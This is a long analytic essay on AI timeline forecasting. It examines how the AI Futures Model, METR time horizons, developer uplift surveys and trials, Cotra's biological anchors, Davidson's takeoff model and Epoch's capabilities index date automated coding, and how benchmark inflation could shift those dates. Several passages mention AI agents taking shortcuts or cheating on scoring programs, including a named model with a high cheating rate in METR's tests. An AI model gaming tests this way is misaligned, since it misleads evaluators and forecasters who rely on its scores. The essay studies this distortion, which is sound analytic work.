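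titotal's most damaging objection was that the saturation forecast disagreed with an interpolation of time horizons. The numbers imply an odd history. Lifland's median has the 80% horizon growing from 15 minutes in early 2025 to about 2.5 hours at saturation 1.8 years later, which is one doubling every 6.5 months. From then on it doubles every three months, even in the runs that are supposed to have a constant doubling time. titotal compared this to progress freezing for two years and then resuming.

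Part of the mismatch arises because the 2.5 hours are measured against the best people, while METR's 15 minutes are measured against its slower contractors. The forecasters later put the difference at a factor of perhaps five. Dividing the starting horizon by five makes the doubling time before saturation about 3.8 months, which is much closer to the three-month doubling time afterward.

Lifland nevertheless accepted the analysis, and agreed in the same reply that RE-Bench could plausibly be left out of the method, saying it was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon paper. The forecasters dropped RE-Bench from their next model.

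Leaving RE-Bench out would have changed Lifland's date only modestly. The first gap ends at an 80% horizon of about 90 hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes 8.5 doublings, or 38 months at the 4.5 months per doubling used in time-horizon extension. The route through RE-Bench takes about 40 months before any speed-ups, with 22 to saturation and 18 for the first gap. With the adjustment for the best people's times, the direct route takes about 49 months. The discount would then apply to METR's horizons instead of RE-Bench scores, and a valid share of 0.9 would again add about 4.5 months. The six later gaps would not change.

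## The AI Futures Model and its three ways of dating automated coding

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 calculations with the AI Futures Model, which estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires and when developers will have that much. The first version estimated the requirement from METR's time horizons, so discounting the horizons delayed the forecast. Since August 2026 the forecasters have given more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Uplift can be overstated too, and replacing the highest estimate they considered with the lowest moves the AC date by more than two and a half years.

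### From time horizons to a date

The model projects effective compute from trends in computing power and human labor, plus the progress from AI's own work on research. A fitted curve relates effective compute to METR's 80% time horizon. The forecaster chooses the horizon that AC requires, and the curve gives the effective compute needed to reach it. The model dates AC to when its projection reaches that amount.

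The model has 33 parameters, but three of them largely determine the AC date in this version:

- the present doubling time of the horizon;
- the horizon required for AC;
- the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which compares the effort needed for each doubling of the horizon, measured in growth of effective compute, with the effort needed for the one before. At 1, every doubling is equally hard. At 0.9, each needs 10% less than the last, so growth is superexponential.

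The forecasters have to calibrate the curve on past progress, and they had treated recent progress as though people had achieved it without help from AI, an error they corrected in August 2026. If AI was already speeding up research, effective compute had been growing faster than they assumed, so each doubling of the horizon had taken more of it. The old approximation therefore made the forecast date for AC too early.

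### The input that moves AC from 2028 to 2049

Changing the growth factor alone could move AC from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa. The 2049 date comes from a factor of 1, which makes each doubling of the time horizon equally hard. Reaching the required horizon then takes many doublings, and the model assumes that computing power grows more slowly after about 2030, which delays the later ones. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine the factor, and expected even rough estimates of uplift to give a narrower range of dates.

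Benchmark inflation weakens the evidence for superexponential growth in METR's data. The best 50% horizon doubled 5.3 times in the 20 months to November 2026. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, each later one must have taken about 8% less time than the one before. Dividing only the latest horizon by the middle discount of 1.5 reduces that figure to about 3.5%. With the high discount of 2.4, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last, and the evidence disappears.

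These differences change the date a great deal. Suppose the doubling time is now four months, the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes (that of Claude Opus 4.6) and the requirement is 2,000 hours, or one working year. The wait is then about 30 months if each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, 36 months if it takes 3.5% less and 58 months if it takes 6% more. By changing this rate, a middle discount delays the date by six or seven months, about three times its direct effect in the earlier 36-month example.

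However, the data were weak evidence even before any discount. A twofold error in one of the two horizons, which is normal for METR's estimates, would put the figure anywhere from a 2% lengthening to a shortening of more than 13%. The calculation also uses calendar time, while the growth factor applies to effective compute. If AI has recently made effective compute grow faster, horizons would double faster even if the growth factor were 1.

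Most of the case for a factor below 1 rests on the same conceptual arguments as in AI 2027, and discounting the scores doesn't affect those arguments. A forecaster who accepts them should change the factor much less than the arithmetic above suggests, while one who relied on the recent data should move it most of the way back to 1.

### How much of the early 2026 revision came from METR

The forecasters' medians for AC moved earlier twice in 2026.

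| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. The forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's suite and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from a median of 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon required for AC from three years to one because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. They also cited evidence from outside METR, such as the rapid growth in sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

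They did not say how much each change contributed, but a rough split is possible for Kokotajlo's two parameters. Starting from the 70-minute horizon of Opus 4.6, the simple growth formula gives these effects:

| Change | If every doubling takes the same time | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months | 18 months earlier | 11 months earlier |
| Required horizon from 3 years to 1 | 6 months earlier | 2 months earlier |

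Kokotajlo's median actually moved by about 18 months, between the two totals. Between three quarters and five sixths of the calculated shift comes from the doubling time, and therefore from METR's data. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, though the forecasters listed no change to Lifland's required horizon.

Inflated scores could explain some of that revision. The model uses 80% horizons, for which a valid share of 0.9 means a k between 2.3 and 3.2. In the extreme case, where all of that inflation built up over two years, a measured doubling time of 4 months would correspond to a true one of 5.0 to 5.6 months, and most or all of Kokotajlo's change would have been a mistake. If half of the inflation (on a logarithmic scale) was already present at the start, the true doubling time would be about 4.4 to 4.7 months, and most of the revision would still be justified.

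The August medians have wide 80% intervals, from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. The forecasters also use their own judgment to adjust the model's output. Lifland moves AC later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, an adjustment that worked well when he made it for the AI 2027 model. Halstead thought a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. From August onward, the forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

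### Uplift and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that by August 2026 the forecasters had found two other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires. Each author weights the three methods, called anchors, and the model combines the results.

The revenue anchor extends the relationship between AI ability and the annualized revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. They guess how much revenue a company would have when it first achieved AC and read off the corresponding ability. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but they expected a slowdown, and their median estimate of current growth was five to seven times a year. At those rates,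 raising the required revenue tenfold delays AC by 14 to 17 months.

Shortcuts on a benchmark don't bring in revenue, so this anchor is less exposed to inflated scores. The calculation does use ECI, but if ECI points are inflated at a steady rate, the error mostly cancels, because a tenfold rise in revenue then corresponds to fewer true points and true ability rises correspondingly more slowly. Revenue is distorted in other ways, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, which don't measure coding ability.

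The uplift anchor uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% by default, since a ceiling of exactly 100% would leave some tasks to people forever. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing. These two values fix the curve, which gives the effective compute at which AI can do all the coding.

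The forecasters give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would have. It isn't clear that any finite time horizon corresponds to one. They also expect growth in uplift to be closer to a plain exponential, so the disputed growth factor matters much less. They concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

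### The three-parameter uplift model

The August update also has a simpler model that gives similar results. It assumes that uplift minus 1, which is the gain from using AI, doubles at a constant rate. If U is today's uplift, A is the uplift that corresponds to AC and D is the doubling time of the gain, the wait is

T = D × log2((A − 1)/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes only the present uplift from Kokotajlo's values.

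| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Doublings needed | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | Top of METR's later trial estimates | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | Bottom of METR's later trial estimates | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |

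A discount on uplift works like a level discount on a time horizon, except that it applies to the gain, which is the uplift minus one. If the true gain is the reported gain divided by k, the date moves D × log2(k) months later. Going from the survey's 4x to Kokotajlo's 2x reduces the gain from 3 to 1, so k is 3 and the delay is eight months.

The formula is very sensitive when uplift is close to 1. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x would be hard to detect in a small trial, but the second gain is five times the first, so the dates are almost a year apart. If AI slows programmers down, the gain is negative and the formula gives no date.

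Changing the other two parameters also shifts the forecast. AC is at 32x in the full model's median case, and using that instead of 20x adds three to four months. Kokotajlo chose 20x because the full model doesn't account for AI doing coding tasks less efficiently than people. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of five cuts the wait from 21 months to 15.

### Staff surveys and controlled trials

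Estimates of how much AI now speeds up programming differ so much partly because they come from two kinds of evidence with opposite biases. Surveys ask programmers how much faster AI makes them, while controlled trials randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and record how long they take.

METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR started a second trial that August with more developers and newer tools, and the AI Futures Project cites the second trial's results as an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. However, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that the data are an unreliable guide to the true effect. More and more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably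 biases the estimate downward. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

A trial can greatly understate the uplift from AI if the developers who gain most don't take part. Suppose a third of developers work twice as fast with AI and the rest work 10% faster. The average uplift is 1.4x, but if everyone in the fast group stays away, the trial measures 1.1x. The true gain of 40% is four times the measured 10%, and using it in the three-parameter model makes AC arrive ten months earlier.

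The trial results are also old by the standards of this model. If they describe the tools of about December 2025 and the gain doubles every five months, an uplift of 1.2x would have grown to 1.6x by August 2026, and the wait would be 25 months instead of 33. A forecaster who enters 1.2x as the present uplift in August therefore applies two discounts, one for using a trial result and an accidental one for using a figure that is eight months out of date.

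Surveys of Anthropic staff put their uplift at 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Taken at face value, the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in ECI. They argued that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but the growth rate would be wrong only if that bias had also been growing.

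That argument holds if staff exaggerate the gain by a constant factor, but the two surveys are not quite comparable. The 1.25x is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x is a geometric mean. If the earlier figure was accurate and the true uplift in April was 2x, the gain doubled every 3.5 months over those seven months, before any correction for Mythos Preview. If the true uplift was 1.7x, it doubled every 4.7 months. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is therefore consistent with staff exaggerating substantially more than before, though he chose it partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the gain was growing more slowly.

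METR (2026) reviewed a survey of this kind, the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and earlier METR research had found that people answering similar surveys are often poorly calibrated. In a separate progress report, METR said that the true acceleration was probably larger than its own trial data indicated. The true figure therefore probably lies between the trial and survey estimates, as does Kokotajlo's 2x, but neither source shows where in that range it falls.

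One advantage of uplift over benchmark scores is that it already accounts for shortcuts. When an agent cheats on a real task, the programmer loses time finding and fixing the problem, which lowers uplift. Discounting uplift for cheating would therefore count the cheating twice. Halstead raised the possibility that such problems will diminish more slowly than technical skill improves, which would slow the growth of uplift.

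### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on uplift inside an AI company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

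METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of ECI. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterward. METR puts the ratio at 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that including other developers' models lowers the ratio to 1.4, and that METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

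METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The AI Futures Project applied that 80% to the measured acceleration, which puts progress at 1.9 times the old rate. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.3 if the measured acceleration is 1.4, and between 1.1 and 2.5 over the range of METR's alternative analyses.

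This figure is not comparable with the uplifts in the table above. It describes the overall pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power, so AI would have to speed up programmers and researchers by much more than 1.7x to produce it. In METR's simpler timeline model, for instance, doubling research labor raises research output by at most about 27%. On that assumption, AI would have to multiply research labor by at least 4.5 to make research 1.7 times as productive, unless it also helped in other ways, such as by choosing better experiments. Doubts about the 4x uplift reported in staff surveys therefore apply to the 1.7x as well.

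Benchmark inflation could affect the 1.9-fold speed-up only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. If newly learned shortcuts or leaked answers supplied 4 of the recent 29 points a year, true progress would be 25 points a year, or 1.7 times the old rate. AI's share of the speed-up would then make progress about 1.5 times as fast, instead of 1.7. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. The index therefore depends more and more on a few hard tests and on the assumptions used to rate their difficulty.

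Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The benchmark trend behind the 1.9 is public, but the 80% depends mainly on METR's reading of private data. METR wrote that much of this data had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite these limits, but noted that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work.

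### The November 2026 revision

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published five days after METR's assessment, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with SAR would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the world's best human researchers. SAR is a harder milestone than AC because the AI must also choose research directions and interpret results well. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

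They named METR's assessment as the most important reason for the change and reached their forecast by several methods.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending recent growth in research taste, the judgment needed to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
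| Extending the automation levels Anthropic reports for its own research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date depends most on METR's estimate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7x by November. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up therefore leaves a small group in which most of the inputs happened to favor fast progress, with a median date of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 moves the date later, because the speed-up then grows more slowly than in most of those runs.

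This filtering treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose the true speed-up is either 1.7x or 1.2x, the August model was right to give 1.7x a 4% chance, and METR was five times as likely to arrive at its estimate if the speed-up was 1.7x than if it was 1.2x. The chance of 1.7x then rises to only about 17%. The authors concluded instead that their model had been wrong, which is reasonable, since its low probability came from their own earlier judgments about the inputs. But the size of their revision depends on trusting METR's estimate far more than the old model.

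The dates based on staff reports and Anthropic's automation levels have a different problem, since both inputs come from the company. If staff exaggerate their uplift, the method that uses their reports should put SAR later than mid-2028. But the authors think an exponential is too conservative for uplift, and the method doesn't account for automation speeding up later progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had earlier written an explainer largely endorsing METR's findings, but thought people were now updating too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that the compute Anthropic uses for experiments probably contributed. If experiment compute explained half of the acceleration and AI the other half, AI would have sped up progress by about 1.45x. Tadepalli also objects to treating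 METR's assessment as evidence about what comes after automated research. An AI that can replace AI researchers may still need data from other fields before it can match experts in them, and METR did not study that step.

### Why agreement between the anchors is weak evidence

In August the three anchors gave similar dates for AC. This struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without first working out what dates they implied. The agreement would be good evidence for those dates if the three methods had independent errors. If each method were typically wrong by 12 months, the average of the three would typically be wrong by about seven months with independent errors, but by nearly 11 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.7.

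The errors in the three anchors are probably correlated, because the same people chose the AC requirement for all of them. Someone who expects coding automation soon will tend to choose a shorter horizon, a lower revenue and a faster-growing uplift. Kokotajlo's impression of Opus 4.6, which lowered the required horizon, could easily have raised the estimate of uplift too. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that the authors might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift inputs.

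The authors' August medians for AC differed by more than two years, though they had the same model and evidence. Some of that gap comes from Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes. In an earlier reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, an author guessed that the largest difference outside the explicit parameters was one of "vibes", because Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating from today's coding agents led to AC in 2027 or 2028.

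All three anchors estimate the effective compute required for automated coding, and the model uses the same projection of effective compute to turn each estimate into a date. If that projection is too fast, all three dates are too early. The revenue anchor and the correction to the survey trend both use ECI, so benchmark scores influence even the anchors meant to reduce the model's dependence on them.

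Adding the new anchors nevertheless reduces the direct effect of discounting METR's horizons. The combined forecast gives uplift the most weight, so the time-horizon anchor must have less than half. If a discount delays that anchor by nine months, the combined forecast moves by roughly four months at most, provided the uplift and revenue estimates stay the same.

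## Compute-based models and the benchmarks hidden in them

The three anchors of the AI Futures Model share one projection of effective compute, and older timeline models consist of little more than such a projection and an estimate of how much effective compute a milestone needs. Contamination and cheating can still affect these forecasts because their figures for algorithmic progress are based on test scores, even though scores don't appear explicitly in either part. Current estimates attribute roughly half or more of the growth in effective compute to algorithmic progress.

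### The basic calculation

Let R be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute still to cover. Let c be the yearly growth in physical training compute and a the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, both in orders of magnitude. Then

years = R / (c + a)

METR's eight-parameter model of February 2026 assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so c is 0.41 and a is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. At those rates, combined growth of four orders of magnitude takes 3.6 years. If rising benchmark inflation accounts for a quarter of the measured growth in software efficiency, a falls to 0.52 and the same combined growth takes 4.3 years, eight months longer.

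The discount applies only to a, because estimates of c come from chip sales and company spending. It matters less when physical compute grows faster. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists findings that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. With fourfold growth in c, the same discount delays the forecast by about six months.

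### How a higher score turns into a better algorithm

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute an old model and a new one need to reach the same benchmark score. This method overstates progress only if the new model's score is more inflated than the old one's, because equal inflation roughly cancels out.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this comparison with a scale of capability that combines 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

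C = g × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and g the gain in capability from more compute. The remaining term, b, stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated g from families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

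This method assigns to b whatever compute doesn't explain, including any growth in inflation. The leading models' total capability rose by about 0.55 a year. If inflation supplied 0.074 of that, it would be 13% of the total gain but a quarter of the algorithmic part, and true algorithmic progress would be a little under 4x a year instead of 6x.

The same paper found that one unit of capability goes with a roughly 40-fold longer horizon, so the earlier discounts on METR's horizons can be converted into shares of measured algorithmic progress. If the discount factor k built up from nothing over two years, which is the extreme case, the low discount (k = 1.1) would account for about 4% of that progress, the middle one (1.5) for 18% and the high one (2.4) for 40%. A quarter is therefore a fairly harsh assumption for tests as carefully reviewed as METR's. It may not be harsh for the public benchmarks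 that make up most of the 38, since few of their publishers check runs for cheating.

### How uncertain the rate is without any discount

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ from one another by far more than a plausible discount would change any of them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a gain of about 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two other estimates of 3x to 4x, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The table applies the formula to four of these rates, with compute growing 2.6-fold a year and four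 orders of magnitude to go.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Source | Wait | Wait if a quarter is inflation | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.5 years | 5.2 years | 8 months |
| 5x | METR's eight-parameter model | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 8 months |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.4 years | 4.0 years | 8 months |
| 10x | Epoch AI | 2.8 years | 3.4 years | 7 months |

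The delay is nearly the same in every row, while going from 3x to 10x shortens the wait by 20 months.

The 3x estimate is the least exposed to shortcuts. It is based only on how well models predict the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank, so there is no scoring program to exploit. Some contamination is possible, since many later models have probably trained on Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues also warned in 2024 that researchers may have adopted more favorable ways of evaluating their models over time, though they judged the yearly improvement too large for that to explain. But the estimate leaves out post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. That stage has driven much of the progress since 2024, and models can learn to take shortcuts in it.

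Other estimates depend heavily on how performance is measured. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated that the compute needed to classify images at a given accuracy halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. Few models reach the highest threshold, so if leaked test data lifted one or two recent models over it, progress would look extremely rapid. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with a different index of model performance and got a rate ten times that of the Rosetta Stone paper.

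Ho says that tuning to benchmarks could make measured progress overstate real progress. He guesses that this should make people only slightly more skeptical, since models carry some of their gains over to other tasks, but he wishes he could be more precise. He thinks most of the measured progress may come from better training data, much of it aimed at the tasks developers want their models to do well. That makes it hard to tell better training from practice for the test.

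The formula also treats c and a as independent, which may be a larger error than inflation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested older and newer designs in small training runs and found that the gains depend on scale. The switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made up 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in the smaller runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times the compute. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas could therefore come from old ideas that produce larger gains as training runs grow. If so, slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. In the example, halving c alone lengthens the wait from 3.6 years to 4.4, and halving both c and a lengthens it to 7.2. The experiments compared prediction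 error at scales far below those of real models, so applying the result to real models requires a long extrapolation.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Later compute-based models revised the one in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra made several guesses at the compute needed to train a transformative AI, most by analogy with biology. One started from the computing capacity of the human brain. Another added up the computation in the brains of all animals over evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations, compared with about 10^23 for training GPT-3. Cotra weighted the guesses and projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when effective compute would reach them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

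Only the algorithmic input came from benchmarks. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute newer image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate for her model because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers could optimize directly, which nobody could yet do for a transformative AI. The 30% a year in the final model is about half the rate that a 16-month halving implies, on a logarithmic scale.

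The first well-known compute-based forecast already included a large discount on benchmark progress, which made the forecast worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an assessment by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts actual algorithmic progress at about 200% a year and names the forecast's low estimate of it as the main reason the date was too late. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2020, and progress on hard targets was much faster. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites a 2022 paper that had already found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months.

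The mistake adds about six years to the forecast. Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude and says physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year recently. At that rate, covering the distance takes 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year and under 12 if they improve by 200%. Cutting the 200% rate by a quarter for inflation adds only a year and a half. Cotra's reasoning about narrow tasks was sound, but a forecaster has to apply such a discount to a measurement that represents the frontier.

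Cotra stated the model's compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster updating the model in 2026 must count six years of algorithmic gains toward that requirement. At 3x a year, those gains come to 2.9 orders of magnitude. If a quarter of that is inflation, today's models are 0.7 orders of magnitude further from the requirement than they seem, and future progress is also slower than it seems. With four orders of magnitude apparently left and compute growing 2.6-fold a year, the delay is about 19 months, compared with eight if only future gains are discounted.

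Time horizons matter much less here. Cotra varied the compute requirement according to whether an AI must plan over seconds, weeks or years, and METR's results have since ruled out the shortest option, even after any reasonable discount. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours to days, barely changes the model's output.

### Davidson's takeoff model

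Cotra's model assumes that spending and algorithmic progress continue on trend regardless of what AI can do. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) makes both respond to AI. As AI becomes more useful, companies invest more in chips and research, and AI does a growing share of the research. Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. The model calculates this time by dividing the gap in effective compute between the two levels by the average speed at which effective compute grows. Including the feedback from AI to investment and research moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

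Benchmark scores affect the model through the starting rate of algorithmic progress, which Davidson, like Cotra, lowered to allow for tuning to benchmarks. They can also affect the estimate of the compute required for full automation. In 2025 John Crox reran the model with Epoch AI's figures for effective compute, which had grown about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Crox also used RE-Bench results and surveys of AI researchers to judge that AI could already do roughly 1 to 10% of AI research tasks. This was more than the model predicted at that level of compute, so Crox lowered the requirement for full automation. The rerun gave a date of 2030.

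Inflated scores would push both changes in the same direction. If newer models passed RE-Bench partly through shortcuts, their algorithms would look better than they were, and the compute needed to automate research would look smaller. A forecaster who corrects the growth rate for inflated scores should therefore check whether the compute requirement came from the same scores. Correcting both is not double counting here, because one correction changes the estimated rate of progress and the other changes the estimated compute requirement.

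### Epoch AI's models and its pooled index

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, estimates the compute requirement without using pass rates. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows, to calculate how much compute would make the model's text hard to distinguish from a person's over a passage of a given length. GATE, a later Epoch AI model, adds an economy in which automation raises output and some of that output pays for more compute. Both models still multiply physical compute by gains in software, so the estimates in the table above affect them too.

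The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the AI Futures Project uses in its revenue anchor, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in it. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ECI, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI fits all three to the available scores. Since November 2026 it has done so with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each.

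Pooling benchmarks into one index dilutes inflation only when the inflation is isolated. Suppose a model has scores on ten similar benchmarks and leaked answers raise one of them by 10 percentage points. The index rises by about a tenth as much as it would if it were based on the leaked benchmark alone. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each benchmark also has its own noise term, so one whose scores often disagree with the rest counts for less. But a model needs only four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, and one leaked benchmark out of four can supply about a quarter of the evidence.

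If every benchmark is inflated by 10 points, the index absorbs the whole error because the data include no uninflated scores for comparison. The size of the error in ECI points depends on the benchmark's slope. Near a 50% score, 10 benchmark points are worth about 5 ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 2 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* dashboard put growth at 15.5 ECI points a year in December 2025, so the error would equal between six weeks and four months of progress. It would affect the growth rate only if it had built up over the period.

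A model that has learned to exploit weak scoring programs will probably do so on many benchmarks, so shortcuts are more likely to inflate many of its scores than just one. The index includes these runs unless the benchmark's publisher has already removed them. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating rate stood out in METR's tests, scored 162 in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listing, and GPT-6 Astra led with 166. The four-point gap equals about three months of progress, so a modest difference in cheating between the two models could have hidden much of the real gap.

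Score inflation confined to a few benchmarks might show up as a poor fit to the pooled scale. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified, whose solutions are public, was worse than useless for predicting METR's horizons, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than its overall capability implied. They interpret the Claude result as specialization, since Anthropic concentrates on code, but contamination would produce the same pattern. They suggest restricting the index to trusted benchmarks or giving those more weight. This would help, although using fewer benchmarks would make each model's score less certain.

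### METR's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model for METR leaves out time horizons altogether. It follows f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and S, the efficiency of software:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(C × S / E)))

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

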